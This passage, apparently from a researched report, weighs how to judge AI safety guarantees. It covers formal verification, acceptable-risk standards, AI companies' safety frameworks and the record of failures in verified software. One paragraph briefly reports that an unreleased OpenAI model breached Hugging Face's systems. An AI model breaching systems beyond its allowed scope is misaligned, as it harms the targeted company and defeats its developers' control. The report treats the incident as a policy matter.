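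Supporters reply that the verifier can check what the AI model proposes without looking inside the model. In the reservoir example, it examines only the proposed release of water. The world model must include everything that could happen, but it does not have to predict exactly what will. An inflow range of 0 to 10 units an hour can be correct even if nobody can forecast tomorrow's rain. A monitor can also compare the real inflow with the model and hand control to a cautious backup system if the two do not match. In the DNA example, the machine could refuse any sequence not on a biosafety board's approved list, so the proof would not need to cover human biology.

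These replies answer the objection about model weights, but only partly answer the one about the world model. A wider range makes the model more likely to be right but the specification harder to meet. If engineers raise the maximum inflow to 14 units an hour and the gates still release at most 12, no controller can guarantee that the reservoir never overflows. The engineers must then build larger gates or assume that severe storms do not last, which is another claim about the weather. The monitor helps only if it leaves operators time to act. They can respond to an exceptional inflow when the reservoir is at 60 units, but at 99 they may be too late.

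The approved list of DNA sequences leaves the biological question to a board of experts, who may answer it better than a theorem prover could. The machine then only has to enforce the list deterministically, much like the hotel system.

Supporters point out that testing also relies on assumptions about the world, and that their method at least lets others inspect those assumptions. They do not promise to make every AI system safe. They consider power grids and supply chains good candidates for guarantees, and natural language too open-ended for a formal specification. This leaves a gap in their case, because much of the urgency comes from general-purpose AI that talks to people and acts on their behalf, while the most plausible guarantees are for narrow systems that engineers already understand well.

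### From guaranteed AI to verified software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), listed as Dalrymple's affiliation on the 2024 paper, is putting £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA originally divided the work into three areas: a language for world models and specifications, AI that helps experts build models and train verifiable autonomous systems, and real-world uses of AI with quantitative safety guarantees.

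The emphasis has since moved towards using AI to verify other things. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now starts from the problem that AI agents write software much faster than people can check it. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that fleets of agents would use to produce formally verified artifacts. The programme still covers physical systems. One of its projects, *ARIA SAGEflex*, concerns AI agents that balance supply and demand on electricity grids, and includes plans to develop a graded series of test problems.

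ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the teams' aims more than their results. It marks some of the theory projects as closed and others as active, including one at Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents. The theory teams are meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. A rolling call for cybersecurity projects is open.

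Software suits these methods better than rivers or human bodies do, because a program's code is available in full and its behaviour follows exact rules. Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries show that AI can already do such work at scale. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making AI itself safe. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at the tasks it does best, so people will go on using unverified systems. And a tool that only gives advice becomes an agent once someone adds a simple loop to carry out the advice.

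## The case for judging risk by its consequences

How reliable a reservoir's gates need to be depends on what lies below the dam. An overflow every fifty years may not matter above an empty field, but it would above a town. If the tolerable probability of an AI safeguard failing also depends on the harm the failure would do, then matching the failure rate of an existing system is the wrong target.

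The comparability argument partly allows for this, since it compares risks, and risk includes severity. But it assumes that the risk people already live with is a suitable benchmark, which engineers and psychologists were arguing about half a century ago.

### Tolerated risks and accepted risks

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a way to measure how much risk a society accepts. He thought that society had reached an acceptable balance between the benefits and harms of technology through trial, error and correction. If so, accident statistics show how much risk people will accept for a given benefit.

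Starr compared death rates with estimated benefits for activities such as driving, flying and using electricity. Acceptable risk seemed to grow with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable. People also seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards of equal benefit, such as food preservatives. They appeared to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease.

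Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data and got different results. For voluntary activities, risk grew as the benefit raised to the power of 1.8. For involuntary activities, it grew as about the sixth power of the benefit, although that curve rested on only three data points. The two curves crossed, so no single factor separated voluntary from involuntary risks.

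The estimates of benefit were uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much the economy would shrink without it. Otway and Cohen point out that the output of the utility industry suggests about $100 at most. Under a cubic law, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000.

Better data would not settle the matter, because statistics show what people put up with, which may be more than they accept. A commuter may take a dangerous road every day because no other road leads to work. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein write in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that Starr assumed society had already reached an "essentially optimum" balance, and that doubts about such assumptions led psychologists to ask people directly. In an early survey, 76 members of the League of Women Voters judged the risks and benefits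 of 30 activities and technologies. Across many such surveys, people tended to regard the current risks of most activities as unacceptably high. They tolerated more risk from activities they thought beneficial, as Starr had claimed, but their judgements depended on how familiar and controllable the risk was, who bore it, and whether it could cause a catastrophe, as well as on whether it was voluntary.

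People answering a questionnaire don't have to pay for the safety they ask for, so they may ask for more than they would pay for. The surveys are therefore better evidence that tolerated and accepted risks differ than of what level of risk is acceptable. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argues that anyone judging a technology's risk should also consider its benefits and the views of everyone exposed to the risk. If a company tolerates one leak every ten years from its document store, that does not show that the people named in the leaked files accept the risk, or that they would accept the same risk from a less useful product.

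### How engineers set limits on risk

Safety engineers use comparisons with existing systems, but they also set limits according to the harm a failure would do.

The French railway rule GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "at least as good overall") requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. This allows trade-offs. For example, a driverless metro may introduce some risk from faulty door controls if it removes at least as much risk from drivers' mistakes.

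GAMAB resembles the comparability argument and shares Starr's assumption that the existing level of risk is acceptable. It works best when an equivalent system exists. A new metro line can be compared with an old one, but it is less clear what to compare with an AI agent that reads a company's email, writes software and makes payments.

British health and safety law requires employers to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer can omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In its guidance, the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, sets rough limits for intolerable risk at a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Below about one in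 a million, it usually asks for no further action.

Suppose an AI assistant leaks confidential files as often as the document store it replaces, and that a day's programming would halve the leaks. The assistant passes a GAMAB test, but under an ALARP test the company would still have to do the programming.

Aviation regulators set stricter probability limits for failures with worse consequences. For large passenger aircraft, a "catastrophic" failure is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such failure may have an average probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. The limit is one in ten million for the next most serious class, called "hazardous", and one in 100,000 for "major" failures. Regulators also prohibit designs in which a single fault could cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely that fault is.

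European certification guidance explains where the one-in-a-billion figure came from. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed 10⁻⁷ such accidents per hour. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

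10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

This absolute limit began as a comparison with the past. Regulators turned that comparison into a fixed number, so a manufacturer cannot relax its standards when a rival's aircraft start to crash more often.

Even with a limit per hour, total harm still depends on how many hours a system is used. In a fleet that flies three million hours a year, a given failure at the limit would happen about once every 330 years, and one of the hundred failures would happen about every three years. AI agents that together run for a million hours a day would accumulate a billion hours in less than three years.

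Demonstrating such low rates by testing is a separate problem, and a particularly difficult one for software. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that engineers can measure how often hardware parts break down at random. Software failures are systematic, because they come from design mistakes that remain until somebody changes the design. Aviation authorities therefore require more rigorous development and checking of software where an error could do more harm, rather than asking manufacturers to prove a failure rate.

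Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, recommends a similar approach to software in general. Developers should require more confidence in software when its failures would have worse consequences and when it is more automated, since people are less likely to notice a problem and step in when a system is highly automated. Shaw also warns that successful products tend to take on new responsibilities. An AI assistant that a company approved for drafting invoices may later pay them, and each error could then do more harm even if the error rate stays the same.

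### Equal probabilities and unequal harm

Suppose two AI safeguards each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. One protects a hotel's booking assistant, and its failure would expose guest records at a cost of $200,000. The other prevents people from using a powerful model for cyberattacks, and its failure would cause $200 billion of damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, so the second failure would be roughly at that threshold.

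The expected harm is the probability of failure multiplied by the damage:

- Booking assistant: 0.001 × $200,000 = $200 a year
- Powerful model: 0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million a year

The second safeguard would have to fail only once in a billion years for its expected harm to match the first's. A supporter of the comparability argument can accept this calculation and compare expected harm instead of probabilities. The example therefore refutes only the cruder claim that equal failure rates are enough.

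Expected harm may also be the wrong measure, because the hotel could insure against its loss but no insurer could cover the larger one. In some models of public safety, the social impact of an accident that kills *N* people is therefore proportional to *N*ᵅ, where α is greater than 1. If α is 1.5, one accident with 1,000 deaths counts as much as about 31,600 accidents with one death each.

Slovic and colleagues doubt that any simple function of the number of deaths can adequately measure an accident's seriousness. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody immediately, but it greatly damaged the nuclear industry. They suggest that people treated the accident as information about what might happen in future. A minor failure of an AI safeguard could matter for the same reason if it exposed a weakness that many other systems share.

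Giving large accidents extra weight may also increase total deaths, because money spent on preventing them is not available for preventing small ones. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, discusses whether officials overreact to improbable but conspicuous dangers, such as nuclear accidents, and neglect voluntary risks. Someone who thinks they do could keep α at 1 and still agree that the second safeguard needs to be a million times more reliable.

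Conventional software can also fail on a large scale. Shaw describes how the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file on 19 July 2024. It disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals, banks and airlines, and caused an estimated $5 billion or more in damage. That is only about $600 per computer, and the same failures spread over several years might have attracted little attention. But airlines and hospitals lost many computers at once, which a count of defects or of failures per device would not show.

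### Measuring AI companies against their rivals

After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Some of these frameworks compare a model's risk with that of competitors' models.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI uses two kinds of baseline. To decide which capabilities to track, it considers whether a model would make possible some severe harm that nobody could achieve with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. A new release by a competitor does not change what was possible in 2021. But a clause headed "Marginal risk" allows OpenAI to change its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and could then adjust its safeguards only under these conditions:

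- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is easiest to defend for deliberate misuse. If criminals can already get the help they want from a rival's unprotected model, refusing the same requests may prevent little harm. The reasoning fails for harm that a model causes by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. A rival's dangerous model does not make OpenAI's less dangerous, so the two risks add up. OpenAI's framework covers both kinds of harm, and its first condition should prevent OpenAI from weakening safeguards against the second kind on these grounds.

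Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which they warn could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI's conditions offer some protection against this. However, if ten companies relaxed their safeguards one after another, and each raised the existing total risk by 5 per cent, the total would rise by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though each company might reasonably call its own contribution small.

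GAMAB also uses a moving baseline, but the railway operator compares a new system with one that people already regard as safe enough. If the new system is safer, it can become the benchmark for the next one. Under a marginal-risk clause, the benchmark may be the model whose developer took the fewest precautions.

A fixed limit on acceptable risk would make the cumulative increase easier to see. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies state the maximum risk they will accept in terms of probability and severity, then specify the protection required at each level of danger, and pause if they cannot achieve it. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining such limits. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

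Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent. The scores measure written commitments, not how safe the models are, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

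OpenAI has since supplemented its Preparedness Framework and started to revise it. In May 2026 it published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union and includes a section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

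OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating, the first it had given any model, on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework reserves the Critical rating for capabilities that create a new route to severe harm with "no ready precedent", so by definition no conventional system is a close comparison. The marginal-risk clause still covers Critical capabilities, so the benchmark could be another company's equally unprecedented model.

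### When nobody can estimate the absolute risk

Defenders of comparison can reply that the alternatives require numbers nobody has. Otway and Cohen showed how much an estimate of acceptable risk can depend on its assumptions, even with records of past accidents. No such records exist for a catastrophe that has never happened.

A comparison can avoid some of these unknowns. Suppose an assistant faces *A* attacks a year, a share *s* of them succeed, and each success causes damage *D*. The expected yearly harm is *A* × *s* × *D*. If two assistants do the same job for the same users, *A* and *D* may be the same for both, so the ratio of their expected harms is

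(*A* × *s*₁ × *D*) / (*A* × *s*₂ × *D*) = *s*₁ / *s*₂.

If 1 per cent of attacks succeed against the first assistant and 2 per cent against the second, the expected harm from the first is half that from the second. A company can use this result to choose between them without knowing how many attacks to expect or how much harm each would do.

This works less well when a company compares an AI agent with a conventional document store. Attackers may target them at different rates, and a successful attack on an agent that can send files and make payments may do more damage, so these unknown quantities no longer cancel in the ratio. Even for two similar assistants, the ratio shows only which is safer, not whether either is safe enough.

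Starr's reason for trusting existing levels of risk is also weaker for advanced AI. He thought that societies reached an acceptable balance by correcting their errors, which they can do only if they survive the errors and can undo or limit the damage. Stelling and colleagues argue that some harms from advanced AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave little chance to learn from accidents as aviation did. The comparison with aviation is more persuasive for leaks and fraud, where companies can observe many failures and improve their defences.

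Like comparison, ALARP can work without a precise estimate of the total risk. If a precaution is very cheap and clearly reduces a serious risk, a company can tell that it is worth taking. Khlaaf considers the overall risk of general-purpose models intractable to assess because they have so many possible uses. To make the total risk easier to assess, she proposes that developers first specify the conditions in which a system should operate, then judge the probability and severity of each hazard under those conditions. Broad bands are enough for this. In one of her examples, "occasional" covers probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

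Other safety-critical industries combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument about a system's risk. A safety case can include comparisons if it justifies the choice of benchmark. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. It considers full safety cases a future goal, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

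## Failures in formally verified and memory-safe software

Formally verified software is the hardest case for the comparability argument's first premise, that no deployed security guarantee is absolute, because a proof can cover every input. Verified programs still fail, but how much this supports the argument depends on how often they fail and whether the fault is in the proved code or outside it.

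Statistics for verified software as a whole are scarce. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, identified 65 candidate systems and selected 32 that met their standards for both verification and real use. They compare the systems' size, tools and proof effort, but not the number of defects users found afterwards. The evidence on failures comes from a few systems that outsiders examined closely and from developers' records.

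### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service keeps running if one crashes. The servers keep the copies consistent by following a set of rules called a protocol. Programmers often get these protocols wrong because messages can arrive late, twice or never, and a server can crash at any step.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each has 20,000 to 54,000 lines of code. Over more than eight months, the researchers read the code and specifications, then ran the systems with tools that duplicated and reordered messages and made disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They also searched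 specifically for protocol bugs.

They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

| Part of the system | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects the verified code to the network and the disk. Of its 11 bugs, five involved communication, three disk operations and three limits on resources such as memory. Nine of the 11 could make a server crash or hang.

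One of the disk bugs could destroy data. Verdi saved a snapshot of its state after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on the disk, so a server crash between the two steps lost both. Chapar's protocol assumed a reliable network, but its shim layer used a network service that can deliver a message twice, so an old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one.

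Another Verdi bug is harder to classify. When a recovering server had missed more than 500,000 requests, a function ran out of stack memory and crashed the server. A tool had generated the function from proved code, and the function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim-layer bug because the runtime's limits caused it, though an operator might reasonably say that verified code had failed.

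The bugs in the specifications and tools did not harm the running systems, but they could have hidden bugs that would. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The server discarded duplicate requests anyway, so users were safe. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not regard exactly-once execution as part of the property they had promised. In Chapar, a check in a client program could never fail because it tested something the program had just established.

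Two of the three bugs in IronFleet's tools combined to make the build tool accept any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The developers had packaged the prover, the program that searches for proofs, with incompatible libraries, so it crashed when it started. The build tool stopped reading the prover's output too early, missed the crash and reported success. The third bug made the verifier report success if a user interrupted it. None of the three was in the part of the tools that handles proof logic.

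For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems in everyday use and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. These are mature products whose developers had every reason to get the protocol right, so this is good evidence that the proofs worked. But the protocol bugs were only about 2 per cent of the 555 bugs in the sample, so a perfect proof of the protocol would have left nearly all the known bugs in place. Single-machine storage accounted for 230 bugs and management tools for 160.

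Fonseca and colleagues point out that the bug totals for the verified and unverified systems are not comparable. The unverified products have far more features and users, and the researchers took those products' bugs from existing reports but searched the prototypes for new ones. Three prototypes and 16 bugs are also a small sample. The search concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, so it may have missed faults in the compiler or operating system.

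### HACL* and the dispute over libcrux

Research prototypes may be less reliable than software that people depend on. HACL* is a cryptographic library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. It is written in F*, a language for writing programs together with proofs about them. Bhargavan (2026), who was closely involved in building HACL*, describes its record in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*.

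About 245,000 lines of verified F* generate the library's 135,000 lines of lower-level code. Another 1,800 lines of unverified C, called stubs, handle matters such as differences between processors. The stubs are little more than 1 per cent of the size of the generated code. In nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. Users more commonly found bugs in the stubs, often by running the library on a type of computer the developers had not tested. Bhargavan does not give the total number of stub bugs, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from this account.

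Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, also develops libcrux, a newer library that combines HACL* code with fresh implementations in Rust. In early February 2026, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* reported vulnerabilities in libcrux and related Cryspen libraries. Bhargavan responded on 12 February that several bugs had been found in libcrux but that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

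Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software disagreed. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026, last revised in June) covers 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, another Cryspen library. Nine are in unverified code. One of these made the library produce different results on different processors and caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four are in specifications and proofs, on the verified side of the boundary.

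Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, which uses another name for Cryspen, explains three of those four. They concern ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. Part of ML-KEM expands a compressed number *x* of *d* bits using the formula

⌊(3329*x* + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋,

where the half brackets mean rounding down. Adding half the divisor before dividing makes the result round to the nearest whole number. The specification always added 1,664 instead, which is correct for the reverse operation, where the divisor is 3,329. For *d* = 4 and *x* = 1, the standard gives 208 and the specification gave 312.

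The program that users ran had the correct formula, so an attempt to prove that it matched the specification would have failed and exposed the error in the specification. But Cryspen's build system was set to accept that proof without checking it. The specification of encryption was also missing a step. This second error survived for the same reason, and the running code was again correct.

The third error was a proof's false statement that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, fit in a single bit. A developer had apparently copied the limit from a similar statement about 1-bit numbers. Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully verified, but the default settings skipped the check because it was slow, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that turned it on.

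Both sides can defend what they said about "verified code". None of these three errors made the running program give a wrong answer, so Bhargavan's statement may be true of the code itself. Bhargavan also wrote that not all of libcrux was verified yet and that users should ask which guarantees applied. But a user who relied on the documentation would have believed a machine had checked proofs that it had never checked. For that user, the missing check matters more than the wrong constant, because an unchecked proof gives no protection against later mistakes in the code.

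Each side also has a commercial interest, since Cryspen sells verified software and Symbolic Software sells security audits. The specific errors are easy to confirm from the public code, whoever reports them. The number of errors is less informative because it depends on how hard and how widely people look. Symbolic Software counted 11 vulnerabilities by 7 March in *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) and 16 across six projects a month later in *The Verification Facade* (2026), although the software had not become worse in between.

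Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's partly verified cryptographic library. The two projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and how reliably they ran the checks, which suggests that such failures depend on how a project is managed as well as on the mathematics.

### What 106 million test runs found in lean-zip

The failures in lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct, were not caused by an unchecked proof. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

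An engineer writing on kirancodes.me tested lean-zip, a verified program that imitates the widely used zlib library, to see whether an attacker would find anything the proofs had missed. He removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to Claude, in case the AI model gave up early on learning that the program was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 test files based on known kinds of flaw in zlib.

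The fuzzers completed 105,823,818 runs without finding a memory error in lean-zip's own code. The overflow in Lean's runtime was more serious than a bug in a single library because it affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, so it could affect other verified programs. The crash in the unproved archive reader was easier to avoid, since the ordinary unzip program first checks the size declared in the header against the actual file.

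The result is impressive, but the theorems account for only part of it. Lean itself prevents many memory errors, even in unverified programs. The testing tools were also designed mainly to detect crashes and memory errors, so they might not have detected it if lean-zip had decompressed a file into the wrong data without crashing. The theorem covers that kind of mistake, but the fuzzing provides little independent evidence about it.

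### seL4 since 2009

The seL4 kernel has a much longer record than lean-zip. Its first proof, completed in 2009, covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every line of verified code.

The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and deployment, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code, meaning a case where the code does something its specification does not allow. Nor has anyone found a defect in that code that breaks the later integrity proofs, which show that one program cannot alter another's data without permission.

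seL4 can be built in many configurations, only some of which have proofs. Comparing the verified and unverified configurations helps test whether this is due to the proofs or to good programmers and a small program, because the two groups share a design, much of their code and many of their developers. The unverified configurations have a lower defect rate than ordinary software, but they still have defects. For example, the project's change log lists a bug in unverified configurations for one family of ARM processors that let a permitted cache operation crash the whole kernel. The comparison isn't perfect, because the unverified configurations may include newer or more complicated features, but it is fairer than comparing seL4 with an unrelated operating system.

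The count of zero defects comes from the project's own records and covers only verified code. It excludes any flaws in the unproved boot code, assembly and cache management, as well as leaks through the processor, such as Spectre, which the functional correctness proof was not meant to prevent.

### Memory-safe languages

Proving a whole program correct takes a lot of work. Huang and colleagues put the effort for seL4 at about 31 person-years. A less laborious approach is to rule out one class of error in every program written in a particular language. Rust prevents most memory errors through compiler-enforced rules and runtime checks. Programmers can suspend some of the rules in sections marked "unsafe", so this guarantee also has limits.

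Google (2025) measured the effect in Android, its operating system for phones. Android contained roughly five million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, and it fixed that one before release. This gives a density of

1 ÷ 5 million lines = 0.2 per million lines.

Google reports that Android's C and C++ code has historically had close to 1,000 memory safety vulnerabilities per million lines. It cautiously describes the improvement with Rust as more than a thousandfold.

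The Rust figure is very uncertain because it is based on one vulnerability. If vulnerabilities occur at random, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines. Even at the upper end, Rust would have about 900 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than C and C++, so chance alone cannot explain the difference.

Other differences between the two bodies of code might explain some of the thousandfold gap. Researchers have had longer to find flaws in the C and C++ code, and programmers may have used Rust for different kinds of task. But these differences would have to be enormous to account for most of the gap. Android's overall record also suggests that Rust reduces memory-safety flaws. According to The Hacker News (2025), memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 a year by 2024, and in 2025 they made up less than 20 per cent of all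 Android vulnerabilities for the first time.

That last figure also means that more than 80 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities were of other kinds, which memory safety does not address. A bug in hpke-rs, an encryption library written in Rust, shows how serious these can be, though it broke none of Rust's rules about memory. The library's encryption needs a number that never repeats while the same key is in use, and it took that number from a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter would silently return to zero and start repeating. Depending on the type of encryption, an attacker could then read or forge messages.

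Rust may reduce other mistakes indirectly. Google's developers withdrew changes written in Rust about a quarter as often as changes in C and C++, and spent 25 per cent less time reviewing them. Developers withdraw changes for many reasons, so this is weaker evidence about security than the vulnerability counts, but it suggests that the safer code was not harder to maintain.

### AI-written proofs for 123 libraries

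In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published proofs that bring formal verification closer to the scale of ordinary software. The proofs apply to existing libraries, most of which were not designed to be verified. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the proofs' total length at about 180 million lines, some 900 times that of the original seL4 proof.

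As in the earlier buffer example, each theorem covers one test program and inputs below 64 megabytes. It rules out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. The guarantee has further limits:

- It covers only 239 entry points, the places where existing tests call the libraries.
- The program must run as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory.
- The proofs describe code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few desktop computers use, and they assume a simplified model of Linux.

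The theorem therefore does not cover a company's use of one of these libraries on an ordinary server with several threads, although the company may still benefit from the work. OpenNET reports that while attempting the proofs, Claude found and helped fix hundreds of bugs that earlier fuzzing had missed. They included a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading structured text. The libraries had already been through Google's continuous testing service.

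Claude could not prove some of the targets it tried, and Anthropic published the specifications for some of these. Where Claude had to repair a library first, the theorem applies only to the repaired version, so anyone still using the old version lacks both the fix and the guarantee.

The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof about a complete Linux program for x86. Most servers and many personal computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. The proof covers one program, but Leip's team is building a framework that others could reuse.

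It is too early to say how often the 123 libraries will fail within the limits of their proofs, because nobody has used them for long enough since the proofs appeared. The 15-year record of seL4 does not automatically apply to proofs that an AI model wrote in a few weeks. Both sets of proofs are checked equally strictly, but people had years to notice mistakes in seL4's specification.

### Which failures proof prevents

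Three of these investigations give exact counts of the faults on each side of the boundary.

| Software | Proved code that runs | Specifications, proofs and proof tools | Unproved code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| lean-zip and its runtime | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 0 | 9 | 22 |

The 31 faults are not a random sample, and the Verdi function that ran out of memory could arguably be counted in the first column. But the zeros are unlikely to be due only to where people looked, because Fonseca and colleagues spent months searching for protocol bugs and Claude's fuzzers ran for hours on lean-zip's proved code.

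Fonseca and colleagues explain the pattern as redundancy. A programming mistake in proved code survives only if the specification or the checker also contains a mistake that hides it. If programmers make 100 mistakes and the specification is too weak to reveal 2 per cent of them, two survive. In the shim layer, every mistake survives unless a test or a reviewer catches it.

Verification gives weaker protection if someone misreads a standard and writes the same error into both the code and the specification, because the proof will still succeed. The two specification errors in HACL* may have been of this kind, since correcting them also required changes to the code. In libcrux, the code and the specification disagreed, so a completed check would have caught the problem.

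Faults outside the proved code still caused serious failures, including lost data, crashed servers and messages that people could not decrypt. But these faults tended to occur in a small part of the system. In the three distributed systems, the parts where Fonseca and colleagues found bugs typically contained only a few hundred lines. They built tests for those parts that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Ordinary testing would have to cover the whole program to offer the same reassurance.

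These cases partly support the comparability argument's first premise. Every complete system here depended on some unproved part, and nearly all of them failed in that part at some point. But on the evidence so far, the proved code has done what its specification required, and engineers could trace each failure to a particular fault and correct it. It would therefore be misleading to describe a verified component as just another safeguard that usually works.

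Proofs also need maintenance. Bhargavan calls them "living artifacts" because a change to verified code can invalidate its proof. Cryspen's policy is to re-verify the code before accepting any change. The false statement about 12-bit numbers entered libcrux through a change meant to replace an unproved assumption with a proof, and the automatic checks accepted that change.

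## When the proof is right and the specification is wrong

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker would correctly accept a proof that it does. The checker can establish that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification captures what people want.

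Many security theorems have roughly this form:

for every attacker in T and every run of the system, A ⇒ G.

Here T is the set of attackers that the threat model allows, A is what the theorem assumes about the environment, and G is the guarantee. Such a theorem can be true and still mislead its users in four ways:

- G may lack a requirement. Researchers proved that the key protecting a Wi-Fi connection stays secret, but not that a device installs it only once.
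- A may be false in practice. A proof may assume that a program always gets the memory it asks for, but computers run out of memory.
- A may never occur. The theorem then holds vacuously, because "if A then G" is true whenever A is false. One check in an Amazon library applied only to numbers that were below one limit and also above a higher one.
- T may be too small. Researchers proved that certain programs could keep secrets from the operating system, but the proofs did not cover an operating system that lies to those programs.

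### The Wi-Fi handshake

In 2017 nearly all protected Wi-Fi networks used the WPA2 security protocol. When a phone joins such a network, it exchanges four messages with the router, and both sides compute a fresh key from two random numbers and a shared secret, such as the network password. After receiving the third message, the phone installs the key and starts encrypting. For each packet, it uses the key and a packet number to generate a string of bits called a keystream, which it combines with the data. The packet number starts at zero and rises with each packet, so no two packets should use the same keystream.

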